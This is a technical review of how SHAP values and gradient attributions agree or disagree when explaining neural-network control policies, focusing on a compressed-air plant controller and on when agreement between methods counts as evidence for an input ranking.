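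Disagreement was generally stronger on a loan-applicant dataset with 20 inputs. The researchers suggest that more inputs give the methods more ways to differ, and random rankings would have a rank agreement of only 0.05 with 20 inputs, compared with 0.14 with seven. The methods also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a much simpler model.

For a text classifier, KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the other methods was about 0.2 to 0.4. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

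The researchers also asked 25 people, about half of them from industry, which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. They favoured KernelSHAP most, choosing it in two-thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared. Common reasons for choosing an explanation were the method's theory or publication date, a match with the participant's intuition, and a habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had seen such conflicts in their own work, only two mentioned measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

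An agreement figure for one network may not hold for another that performs equally well. The existence of many equally good models that solve a task in different ways is called the Rashomon effect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained up to 100 networks per dataset that differed only in their random starting weights. They kept those whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the best, applied five attribution methods to each, and ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least agreement.

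These rankings varied from network to network. Under feature agreement, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was about 0.65 on every dataset. Even that is probably too high, because the average left out correlations that were not statistically significant. On a dataset of dried beans, the rank of the pair of plain gradients and integrated gradients ranged over nearly the whole list. An engineer who retrains a policy should therefore measure agreement again rather than rely on the old figure.

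The choice of measure also affected how much agreement was found. On two of the datasets, plain gradients and integrated gradients typically disagreed about the top inputs more than any other pair, but the numerical distance between their scores was the second smallest of the ten pairs. Distance depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so two methods that both produce small scores can look similar while ranking the inputs differently.

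Müller and colleagues also found that using too few samples can cause some apparent disagreement. They used KernelSHAP to explain the same predictions repeatedly on a medical dataset with 30 inputs. The average distance between repeated explanations was about 83,000 with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, and 0.2 with 125 samples. Twenty-five samples are too few to determine 30 separate scores, so a comparison at the default setting would mostly have measured noise.

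### Results for control policies

There is less evidence for policies. In the master's thesis *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), Carbone used a linear model tree to approximate a policy trained with DDPG. The tree divides the states into regions and fits a separate linear formula in each. According to Saulières, who counts 17 papers that use them, decision trees are the most common readable substitute for a policy.

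The linear formulas give each input's contribution to the command, and Carbone reports that these contributions "appear comparable" to SHAP values. This is encouraging, because the weights in each formula are the tree's gradients. But the thesis's summary does not quantify the agreement. The tree also only approximates the policy and performs slightly worse on the task, so a difference between the two sets of scores could come from the approximation as well as from the attribution method.

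*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* checks agreement more systematically, although it doesn't include SHAP. It mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the network while keeping the total constant. The researchers summed the scores for each object on the screen, tracked these sums through training, and repeated key analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a method that blurs parts of the image.

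In the game Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, ended up with about 60 percent of their attribution score on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. All four attribution methods showed the Q-value agents' strong focus on the bricks, and changing the bricks' colour severely damaged those agents' play. The methods agreed less about amounts. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did for A2C and PPO, and in a custom version of Pong, every method except relevance propagation put more than 60 percent of its score on the background.

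The continuous-control result was weaker. The researchers trained policies for a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press buttons that either stayed in place or moved during training. Relevance propagation gave the buttons significantly higher scores in policies trained on moving buttons than in those trained on fixed ones. Plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. Relevance propagation also builds on gradients, so the two methods are not fully independent.

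Neither of these studies compares SHAP values with gradients. Krishna and colleagues and Müller and colleagues make this comparison for classifiers, and Bezold and colleagues make it for their compressor policies. None of this work systematically measures how often the two methods agree across control tasks.

### Training a model so that methods agree

Agreement can also be a training target. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained classifiers on a loss with two parts:

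loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement.

The disagreement term falls as the scores from plain gradients and integrated gradients become more correlated. It combines the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, with the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. Exact ranks don't provide a usable gradient for training, so the loss uses a smooth approximation of them.

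They tested the method on three datasets with six or seven inputs each. With λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods on a housing dataset rose from 87 to 96 percent for examples that the network had not seen in training. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56 to 79 percent, although neither was part of the loss. The networks lost some accuracy but still did better than linear models:

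| Dataset | Linear model | Network, ordinary training | Network, trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

On the housing data, the loss of 1.7 percentage points was about half of the network's advantage over the linear model.

Training for agreement made the networks' outputs more nearly linear, but near-linearity alone was not enough. Agreement barely improved when the researchers made other networks similarly close to linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Plain gradients and integrated gradients can rank the inputs differently even for the compressor policy, which is exactly linear.

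The experiment also shows that agreement can rise without attributions becoming more correct. Agreement rose because the special training changed the networks, not because the attribution methods improved. A plain gradient is the exact slope of whichever network it is computed from, so it was as correct before the training as after it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether training for agreement had made the methods uninformative. They added as many random inputs as there were real ones and counted how often at least one random input ranked in the top five. In most cases this became rarer or changed little after the training, but for SHAP on the housing data it rose from 8.7 to 20.4 percent of examples. The test doesn't show whether SHAP had become less accurate or the network had started to respond to the random inputs. In either case, training for agreement had not made SHAP's top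 five a better guide to the inputs that carry real information.

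## A compressed-air controller on which the two methods mostly agreed

In December 2025, Bezold and colleagues published gradient and SHAP rankings for four policies that control an industrial compressed-air system. Both methods ranked tank pressure first for every policy and usually ranked the demand forecast second. The rankings differed clearly for one policy. Several choices common to both analyses limit what either could have found.

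### The plant and the policies

The plant supplies a tool factory. It has one fixed-speed compressor, which is either on or off, and two variable-speed compressors, each rated at 30 kW. Its tanks and pipes hold about 5 cubic metres of air. The researchers recorded pressure, flow and power every five seconds for about two weeks and used the measurements to build a simulation. At each step, the simulated tank pressure p changes by

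Δp = p · ΔV / V,

where V is the storage volume and ΔV is the air supplied minus the air used. A surplus of 0.05 cubic metres in one step therefore raises the pressure by 1 percent.

The researchers trained the policies in this simulation with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They had also tried soft actor-critic, which failed to converge. Each policy network has two layers of 128 units and a long short-term memory (LSTM) component. The network outputs a setpoint for each compressor, and separate low-level controllers carry out the setpoints.

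The published reward contains no penalty for low pressure. Electricity cost, overpressure and switching would all be lowest with every compressor off, so the simulation presumably discourages low pressure in some other way.

On one representative day, the three-compressor plant used about 4 percent less energy under the learned policy than under the factory's installed controller. The policy kept the average pressure lower and stayed within the 8 bar limit. The Compressed Air Challenge's *Compressed Air Systems Fact Sheet #4* (2026), an industry guide, explains that higher pressure makes leaks and unregulated equipment consume more air, but warns that when average pressure is lower, a large change in demand can leave machines with too little pressure. A demand forecast helps a controller prepare for such changes. The study used future consumption values as its forecasts, and the researchers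 left forecast errors and longer performance tests to later work.

The smallest policy controls one variable-speed compressor and has three inputs: the tank pressure, a demand forecast for the next five-second step, and the compressor's current level. The other policies control all three compressors and have five, seven or nine inputs: the pressure, the three compressor levels, and one, three or five forecast values. The longest forecast covers 25 seconds.

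### How the researchers computed the scores

The researchers averaged the gradients over 800 random states. For SHAP, they generated 1,024 random background states and another 120 random states to explain. They used SHAP to explain the sum of all the compressor commands, and they probably used the same sum for the gradients. The paper says only that they backpropagated the policy's output, but PyTorch normally starts a backward pass from a single number.

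The paper does not say what the LSTM's memory contained during either calculation. It calls the policy "Markovian", meaning that the action depends only on the current state. That is true of a policy with memory only if the memory is the same before each state is processed, so the researchers may have reset it to zero each time.

If the researchers reset the policy's memory, neither ranking would reflect anything the policy had learned about keeping track of recent compressor switches. The reward penalises the policy when the fixed-speed compressor exceeds an hourly switching allowance. The paper does not list the remaining allowance among the inputs, so the policy could keep track of recent switches only through its memory.

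### Where the rankings agreed and differed

| Compressors | Forecast values | Inputs | Highest-ranked by gradients | Highest-ranked by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Pressure, forecast | Pressure, forecast |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Pressure, forecast | Pressure, forecast |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | Pressure, first forecast value | Pressure, compressor level 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | Pressure, first forecast value, compressor level 3 | Pressure, first forecast value, compressor level 3 |

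Bezold and colleagues describe the agreement only in words, without a rank correlation or other measure. For the smallest policy, two random rankings would match completely one time in six.

The gradients separated pressure from the other inputs more sharply than SHAP did, which may be partly because the inputs had different ranges. In the policy with three compressors and one forecast value, normalised pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast ran up to about 1. If the policy were linear and both inputs were uniformly distributed, with the forecast starting at 0, each SHAP score would be the slope times a quarter of the input's range. Pressure's range is 0.6 times the forecast's, so the ratio of pressure's score to the forecast's would be about 1.7 times as large with gradients as with SHAP.

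Ranges do not explain the disagreement about the policy with three forecast values so easily, because compressor levels and forecasts both run from about 0 to 1. The two methods gave these scores:

| Input | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor level 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| First forecast value | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The SHAP scores for the forecast and the compressor level are nearly tied, with a gap of 0.01. If the absolute SHAP values for the forecast were spread evenly between zero and twice their mean, the standard error of that mean over 120 states would be about 0.014. This is larger than the gap, so a different random sample could put the forecast second and make the two orders match. The methods would still disagree about how much the compressor level matters, because gradients score the forecast four times as high as the level, while SHAP scores them about equally.

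Bezold and colleagues suggest that compressor levels become more relevant in the larger configurations because inputs interact. A steep switch inside the policy could also produce a small average gradient and a large SHAP value, but the paper doesn't test either explanation.

For the policy with five forecast values, both methods ranked compressor level 3 above the second through fifth forecast values. Bezold and colleagues write in their abstract that compressor-level inputs "play a secondary role", which is true relative to pressure and the first forecast value but doesn't fit well with the lower ranking of the other four.

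### The case for the rankings

Bezold and colleagues call the agreement "robust evidence" that pressure and forecast information govern the policy. They also argue that the ranking makes physical sense, because tank pressure shows whether supply is keeping up with use and a forecast lets the controller act before the pressure changes. They say the compressor levels scored low because the policy only chooses setpoints, which other controllers carry out.

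They supported this account with input sweeps, which vary an input and record the policy's commands. They fixed the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At the lower pressures, the policies increased compressor output as the forecast rose. The single-compressor policy did so smoothly and the three-compressor policies in steps, much as a plant operator would by starting additional machines.

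The sweeps show that the commands respond to the forecast, without relying on either attribution method. But three of the five pressures used are above the 8 bar limit that the policy stayed within during its simulated day. The researchers did not sweep the compressor levels, so the sweeps can't show whether level 1 matters as much as the first forecast value.

In scatter plots for the policy with three compressors and one forecast value, the SHAP values of the two leading inputs, pressure and the forecast, change roughly linearly with their readings. Low pressure and high forecasts raise the total command, and the opposite readings reduce it. This linearity helps explain why the two methods agreed on this policy, since for a linear policy with independent inputs they can differ only because of how widely the inputs vary. The SHAP values for the compressor levels were smaller and noisier,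 with a weak peak at about 0.4.

The researchers also made waterfall plots for nine states, which combine minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, each plot starts at the average output over the background data and adds each input's contribution to reach the output for one state. Pressure made a large positive contribution at its minimum and a large negative one at its maximum. The forecast's contribution was strongly negative at 0 percent and strongly positive at 100 percent. The compressor levels generally contributed little.

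Some totals in these plots exceed 3, the highest possible sum of three setpoints that are each normalised to their maximum. The SHAP values most likely describe the network's raw output, before the software limits it to the compressors' range. If so, the plots overstate how much pressure and forecast change the actual commands in extreme states, because the compressors can't go above full power or below zero.

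The researchers also followed SHAP values over time in two artificial scenarios. In one, demand rose and fell while pressure stayed constant, and the forecast dominated the SHAP values. In the other, pressure followed a wave while demand stayed constant, and pressure became more relevant as it rose and fell. Its SHAP values stayed positive, which fits the scatter plots only if the pressure remained below its background average.

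The researchers prescribed the changing input and held the others fixed, so the policy's commands could not affect the next reading, although the paper calls these trajectories closed-loop. The design also favours the input that changes. In a policy without interactions between inputs, an input held constant has a constant SHAP value, so the steady scores for the compressor levels are not independent evidence that those levels play a minor role.

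### An agent stopped after five training iterations

For contrast, the researchers computed SHAP values for a policy with three compressors and three forecast values after only five training iterations, before it had learned a competent strategy. A compressor level ranked first, and pressure and the forecast had less influence. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned plausible control logic.

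The comparison shows that SHAP does not rank pressure first for every network with these inputs. This is evidence that the choice of random states alone did not produce the result. According to the caption, SHAP "incorrectly" identified the compressor level as most relevant, but nothing in the experiment shows an error. A barely trained network may really respond most to a compressor level, and SHAP's ranking would then be correct even though the policy is poor.

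The researchers give no gradient ranking for this agent, so we don't know whether gradients would also have ranked the same compressor level first. The study therefore doesn't show whether the two methods would have agreed less about an agent with no competent strategy.

### Choices common to both analyses

For each configuration, the researchers applied both methods to the same trained network. They also varied the reward weights and found that the policy still anticipated demand, but they report no attributions for those variants. The published rankings therefore don't show whether another training run would produce the same order.

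Summing the commands particularly affects the scores for the compressor levels. These inputs show how the machines currently share the work, so the policy may respond to them by shifting load from one compressor to another, and such shifts cancel out in the total. Bezold and colleagues say it is unclear whether the levels' low SHAP scores mean that they have little impact, and recommend studying compressor-level decisions in more detail. Scoring each compressor's command separately would be a simple first step.

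Both analyses also used the same normalised inputs. The scaling affects the gradients directly but affects the SHAP values only through the range of physical states the researchers sampled.

Both analyses used only random states, some of which probably could not occur in the plant. The peak near 0.4 in the scatter plots is most pronounced for the fixed-speed compressor, which implies that this compressor was partly on in some states. If the researchers drew each forecast value separately, demand in other states would fall from its maximum to nearly zero within five seconds and then recover. Both rankings average over such states, although simulating a single day would have supplied 17,280 states that the policy actually visited.

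## When agreement counts as evidence for a ranking

Bezold and colleagues took the agreement between gradients and SHAP as evidence that pressure and the demand forecast govern their compressor policies. Agreement supports this conclusion only to the extent that the two methods are more likely to agree on it if it is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the methods would agree on a wrong ranking.

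### How much a second method adds

Agreement between SHAP and gradient attribution isn't needed to support what each method itself calculates. But engineers usually want to draw a further conclusion, such as that pressure dominates the policy, meaning that in normal operation, changes in tank pressure affect the commands more than changes in any other measured quantity.

Suppose an engineer starts out thinking that this claim has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that an attribution method ranks pressure first with probability 0.9 if pressure dominates and 0.3 if it doesn't. When one method ranks pressure first, Bayes' rule gives

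0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The result multiplies the engineer's initial odds of 1 to 1 by 0.9/0.3, which makes them 3 to 1. The effect of a second method depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the first.

| Second method | Agrees if pressure dominates | Agrees if it doesn't | Probability after agreement | Probability after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
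| Independent | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mostly dependent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | cannot happen |

"Independent" here means that, once we know whether pressure dominates, knowing one method's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a high rate of agreement can mislead. When the first method ranks pressure first, the mostly dependent method agrees 91 percent of the time and the independent one 75 percent. Yet agreement from the dependent method raises the probability that pressure dominates by only 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for the independent one.

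### Independent evidence and its imitations

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different procedures lead to it. The standard account is a 1981 paper by William Wimsatt, reprinted in Soler, Trizio and colleagues' *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012). Wimsatt compares a chain of reasoning with a set of parallel routes to the same conclusion. If each of m steps in a chain fails with probability p, the chain succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m, which shrinks as the chain gets longer. If m independent routes each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m, so adding routes makes the conclusion more secure. With p = 0.3, two routes both fail 9 percent of the time, and four routes all fail less than 1 percent of the time.

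The formula p^m holds only if the failures are independent. Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", in which researchers wrongly presume independence, and gives an example from evolutionary biology. In the 1970s, nearly all mathematical models of group selection (natural selection among whole groups of organisms) predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist M. J. Wade then found strong group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles. He identified five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. All twelve models he surveyed made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. The models erred in the same direction even though their equations varied and some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection while others were sceptical.

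However, full independence may be too strict a requirement. Schupbach points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that many convincing sets of experiments lack it. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, he first suspected that the motion was specific to that plant. He then saw it in other pollens, which ruled out that idea, and in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical, and a fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled them all. Each still added support because it could have ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

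On Schupbach's account, a new procedure is valuable if the favoured explanation makes it very likely to repeat the earlier results and a surviving rival explanation makes that very unlikely. It is more valuable if the rival was plausible beforehand and fitted the earlier results well.

In the mostly dependent case, the engineer gives the claim a probability of 0.75 after SHAP ranks pressure first. Suppose the remaining 0.25 is split between a coding error in the SHAP calculation, at 0.05, and a problem that would affect both methods, such as unrealistic states, at 0.20. If a coding error produced SHAP's answer, a separately programmed gradient calculation would match it by luck one time in five, because the policy has five inputs. If the claim is true or a shared problem produced the answer, the gradients agree 95 percent of the time.

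| Explanation of SHAP's ranking | Before the gradients | Chance that gradients agree | After they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure dominates | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Coding error in SHAP | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Artefact common to both methods | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Agreement between SHAP and gradient attribution nearly rules out a coding error, but it makes an artefact common to both methods slightly more probable. The engineer therefore learns something useful about the software but very little about the states.

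Philosophers still dispute how far this reasoning extends from experiments to models, which, like attribution methods, rest on simplifying assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defended agreement among economic models as evidence by appealing to probabilistic independence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, replied that models can't have the kind of independence this argument needs. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts much of this criticism but holds that agreement can raise confidence a little without independence, while high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The step from 0.75 to 0.78 is one of these small gains. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account also has limits when the procedures are models.

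### What SHAP and gradients have in common

SHAP and gradients are both applied to the network the engineer wants to understand. They often also use the same output, the same input normalisation and the same kind of states, as in the compressed-air study. An unsuitable choice of output, normalisation or states can distort both rankings in the same direction.

The shape of the policy can also force the methods to agree. If the policy is linear and all its inputs have the same spread, SHAP must rank the inputs exactly as gradients do, as in the bottom row of the first table. The ranking may well be right, but the agreement adds no evidence for it.

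Rescaling gradients by each input's standard deviation is good practice, but it makes them agree with SHAP on almost any nearly linear policy. An analyst can check how close to linear a policy is by fitting a linear formula to its commands over the sampled states. If the formula reproduces the commands almost perfectly, the analyst should give agreement between the rescaled gradients and SHAP very little weight as evidence for the ranking.

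Agreement about the lowest-ranked inputs also counts for less, because of the bound that gradients place on SHAP values.

Other pairs of attribution methods are even more closely related. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, while accepting that it doesn't prove the learned relationship correct or causal. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, one from the structure of a decision tree and the other by sampling, so their agreement mostly confirms that the values were calculated correctly. LIME differs more, although, like KernelSHAP, it relies on a linear fit.

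Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require different methods to give the same explanation for one model, and require that shared explanation to change for a substantially different model. If SHAP and gradients rank pressure first both in a trained policy and in a policy known to ignore pressure, their agreement on the trained policy is no evidence for the ranking. Each method must also pass a similar test on its own before anyone compares it with another. Schuster and Boge concede that consistent explanations can still be wrong, and that only benchmarks with known answers can show how closely these criteria track correctness.

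For agreement to count as evidence for a ranking, the methods must have the same explanatory goal. SHAP and gradients meet this condition only loosely, because SHAP divides the command's departure from its average among the inputs, while a gradient measures how steeply the command changes with each input. When both rank pressure first, the engineer has learned two useful facts about the policy rather than confirmed one fact twice: small changes in pressure move the command most, and pressure accounts for the largest share of the command's departures from average.

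### Two sensors that always read the same

A policy with a duplicated sensor shows how both methods can make the same mistake. Let

a = 10x₁ − 9x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are readings from two pressure sensors on the same tank. In operation the sensors always read the same value x, so the command is 10x − 9x = x. A rise of 0.1 in the tank pressure raises the command by 0.1, and the policy's gain is 1. The gradients nevertheless have magnitudes of 10 and 9, because each one measures the effect of changing one reading while the other stays fixed, which never happens in the plant.

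Marginal SHAP makes the same unrealistic comparison when it combines the present value of one sensor with a background value of the other. If x is uniform on −1 to 1, the SHAP values are 10x₁ and −9x₂, and their absolute values average 5 and 4.5. Conditional SHAP accounts for the fact that each reading determines the other. Either reading is therefore enough to predict the command x, so each sensor receives x/2, and the absolute value averages 0.25.

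The mistake affects the ranking once the policy has another input. Suppose the command also includes a term 3y, where y is a demand forecast that is independent of pressure and has the same range.

| Input | Gradient | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor x₁ | 10 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Pressure sensor x₂ | 9 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Forecast y | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Gradients and marginal SHAP agree completely and rank the forecast last. In operation, though, the forecast moves the command by 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for pressure.

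Training may not prevent this, because the reward depends on the commands the policy gives, and any two sensor weights that add up to 1 produce the same commands as 10 and −9. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, for example, the policy would behave identically at every step in normal operation, but both methods would rank the forecast first. The methods would therefore agree perfectly on each policy while giving the two policies opposite rankings.

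For an engineer concerned with sensor faults, the scores of 10 and 9 are correct and important. If x₁ alone drifts by 0.1, the command changes by 1, as much as it would if the true pressure rose from the middle of its range to the top. But the ranking does not describe normal operation.

Real sensors also have some noise, which such extreme weights would amplify. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each sensor would add noise of about 0.13 to the command, and a reward that penalises jerky commands would push the weights down. Real policies may still have milder versions of the problem, since their inputs often include near-duplicates, such as forecasts for consecutive five-second steps.

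Sarpong and Commey report a general result by Janzing and colleagues that, for perfectly correlated inputs, marginal and conditional SHAP values can differ by any factor. For x₁ the factor is 20, and it would be 200 with weights of 100 and −99. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to sensors that the policy ignores, so it isn't a general remedy. A simpler solution is to treat the two sensors as one input. Moving both readings together gives a slope of 1, and the pair's marginal SHAP value is x, with an average size of 0.5. Both methods then rank the forecast first.

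### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey state that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that both use the same coalition values, baseline, path and perturbations. Otherwise, it reflects the analyst's choices. They give plain gradients against KernelSHAP as an example of a comparison that fails this condition. On the compressor policy a = 0.2 − 2p + 0.6d, the two methods disagree about the top input only because the forecast varies more than pressure does.

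They recommend several checks before anyone reports a disagreement. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way, then compares the coalition values and baselines, and then measures each method's approximation error against a run with more computation. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after all these checks.

The principle is too strict if taken literally. Plain gradients use no baseline, but if they disagree with accurately computed marginal SHAP values on inputs with equal spreads, that still shows the policy is nonlinear. The effects of different settings are predictable, so an analyst can work them out and attribute the rest to the policy.

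As two methods share more settings, disagreement between them becomes more informative than agreement. At the extreme, KernelSHAP with every coalition included equals the exact Shapley value by a theorem, so a mismatch between the two would prove that one program has a fault, while a match would show only that both work. Similarly, agreement from the mostly dependent method in the first table raises the engineer's confidence only from 0.75 to 0.78, but disagreement lowers it to 0.43.

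It is better to change one setting at a time than to make the methods as different as possible, because when many things differ, nobody can tell which one caused a disagreement. Suppose an analyst keeps SHAP and the output it explains fixed, but replaces random states with on-policy ones. Any change in the ranking then comes from the states, and an unchanged ranking counts as evidence because the new states could have changed it.

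### What the scores at one state cannot settle

SHAP cannot answer some questions, whatever settings the analyst chooses. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider using the scores at one state to infer how the output would respond if a particular input changed by up to some amount δ. For example, an engineer might ask whether raising the pressure a little would raise or lower the command.

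The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its baseline average, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when the function is a sum of one term per input, each input's score depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but plain gradients are not complete.

The theorems also make two assumptions:

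- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline data lies more than δ away from that value.
- The class of possible functions is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the present value with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units of reasonable size satisfy this when the nearby behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, one can choose any nearby behaviour and any score, and some function in the class has both. A policy with a single input x shows how. Let the background values be uniform on −1 to 1, let the present value be 0, and define

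h(x) = −max(0, |x| − 0.2).

The function h is zero between −0.2 and 0.2 and falls below zero on both sides, with an average of −0.32. With only one input, the SHAP value is the present command minus the average command, or 0.32. The policies h(x) + x and h(x) − x have the same command at 0 and the same average as h, so their SHAP values are also 0.32. Near the present state, however, h(x) + x rises with x, h(x) − x falls, and h stays constant.

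Therefore, no test based on the score can be reliable for all functions in the class. Across the class, the test's lowest detection rate is never higher than its highest false-alarm rate, so its worst-case performance is no better than random guessing. The score can be equally likely under both hypotheses, in which case, by Bayes' rule, it leaves their odds unchanged.

This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients succeed at one of these tasks, detecting whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this task, because they also depend on how the function behaves far from the input.

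Combining the methods doesn't avoid the problem for larger changes. The theorem allows any behaviour near the present state, so two policies can have the same gradient and the same SHAP value for an input at that state but respond in opposite ways when the input changes by, say, 10 percent of its range. Agreement between the methods at that state doesn't distinguish the two policies.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, but training might rarely produce the functions that break it, so Bilodeau and colleagues look at typical cases too. For a simple family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and changed single inputs by up to 10 percent of their range. In almost all experiments, SHAP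 and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the response and at detecting large responses. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

None of this shows that a global SHAP ranking is no better than chance, because the theorems concern scores at one state, while a global ranking averages absolute scores over many. The theorems also have several exceptions. Every method recovers the behaviour of a linear policy, and for a small enough change in the input, the gradient alone is sufficient, so agreement from SHAP adds nothing.

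For larger changes, the engineer can run the policy on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the function's slope has a known limit, because a response of a given size must then extend over a certain range of inputs, and enough random trials will hit it. In their example, with ten inputs and a slope limit of 1, a test using about 20,000 evaluations has no false alarms and a more than 90 percent chance of detecting a response of more than 1 percent to a 5 percent change. A policy with a steep switch has a much higher slope limit and needs more evaluations.

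### Conditions under which agreement carries weight

Agreement is most useful for ruling out errors that affect only one of the calculations. Automatic differentiation uses no coalitions or background data, so a mistake in either would seldom make the SHAP ranking match the gradient ranking. If a fault randomly shuffled the SHAP scores of a policy with nine inputs, the top input would match by chance one time in nine and the whole order one time in 362,880. The same reasoning applies to noise from too few KernelSHAP samples. But if the data-preparation program swaps the labels of pressure and forecast, both rankings will mislabel those inputs in the same way.

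Agreement on a high score can also rule out some explanations that involve the policy. A steep switch in the command that lies outside the sampled states can give an input large SHAP values and a gradient of zero, while a tiny, rapid ripple in the command can give it small SHAP values and a large gradient. If pressure scores high on both measures, neither effect can fully explain its rank.

Agreement between SHAP and gradient attribution supports a claim about normal operation only if the two methods could have disagreed. The policy should be clearly nonlinear over the sampled states, or the inputs should differ enough in spread for plain gradients and SHAP to rank them differently. The gap between the leading scores should be larger than their sampling error. The comparison should also group near-duplicate inputs, since both methods can exaggerate their importance.

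The states are the most important thing to check, because they are the most likely source of an artefact common to both methods and are easy to change. In the breakdown above, after the methods agreed, the engineer gave a probability of 0.78 that pressure dominates and 0.21 that the agreement was a common artefact. Suppose that artefact comes from using random states, and the engineer repeats the SHAP calculation on states from a recorded run. Suppose also that pressure would rank first again with probability 0.95 if it dominates, 0.2 if the random states caused the earlier agreement, and 0.95 if a coding error did, which is the remaining possibility. If pressure does rank first, the probability that it dominates rises to 0.93. That increase is five times what the second method added on the random states.

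## Tests that can show a ranking to be wrong

An engineer can test a ranking without using a second attribution method. The usual options are to disable an input while the policy runs, retrain the policy without that input, alter inputs in recorded states, randomise the network's weights, or apply the attribution method being tested to a policy whose rule is already known. These tests check different claims, so a ranking can fail one test and still be right about another claim.

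### Blinding one input at a time

A blinding test replaces one input with a constant while the policy runs and measures the effect on the return. The claim that performance depends mainly on the top-ranked inputs is wrong if blinding a low-ranked input greatly reduces the return, or if blinding a top-ranked one makes no difference.

Engelhardt and colleagues ran this test on their lunar lander and five simulated robots. They computed each input's SHAP importance from 1,000 states, replaced one input at a time with its average over those states, and ran 100 episodes. If SHAP importance predicts which inputs the policy depends on, replacing inputs with higher scores should produce lower returns, giving a correlation near −1 between importance and return.

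| Task | Inputs | Return with all inputs | Correlation of importance with remaining return | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 354 | −0.91 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 279 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,470 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 5,967 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 12,098 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,660 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

SHAP importance was a good guide to which inputs mattered in the two simplest tasks and a rough one in three others, where many lower-scored inputs mattered more than higher-scored ones. It was uninformative in Hopper, a one-legged robot, because losing any input cut the return to almost the same low level. The researchers watched episodes in which a low-ranked input had proved crucial and found that the robot had fallen over or left the range of states the simulation allows.

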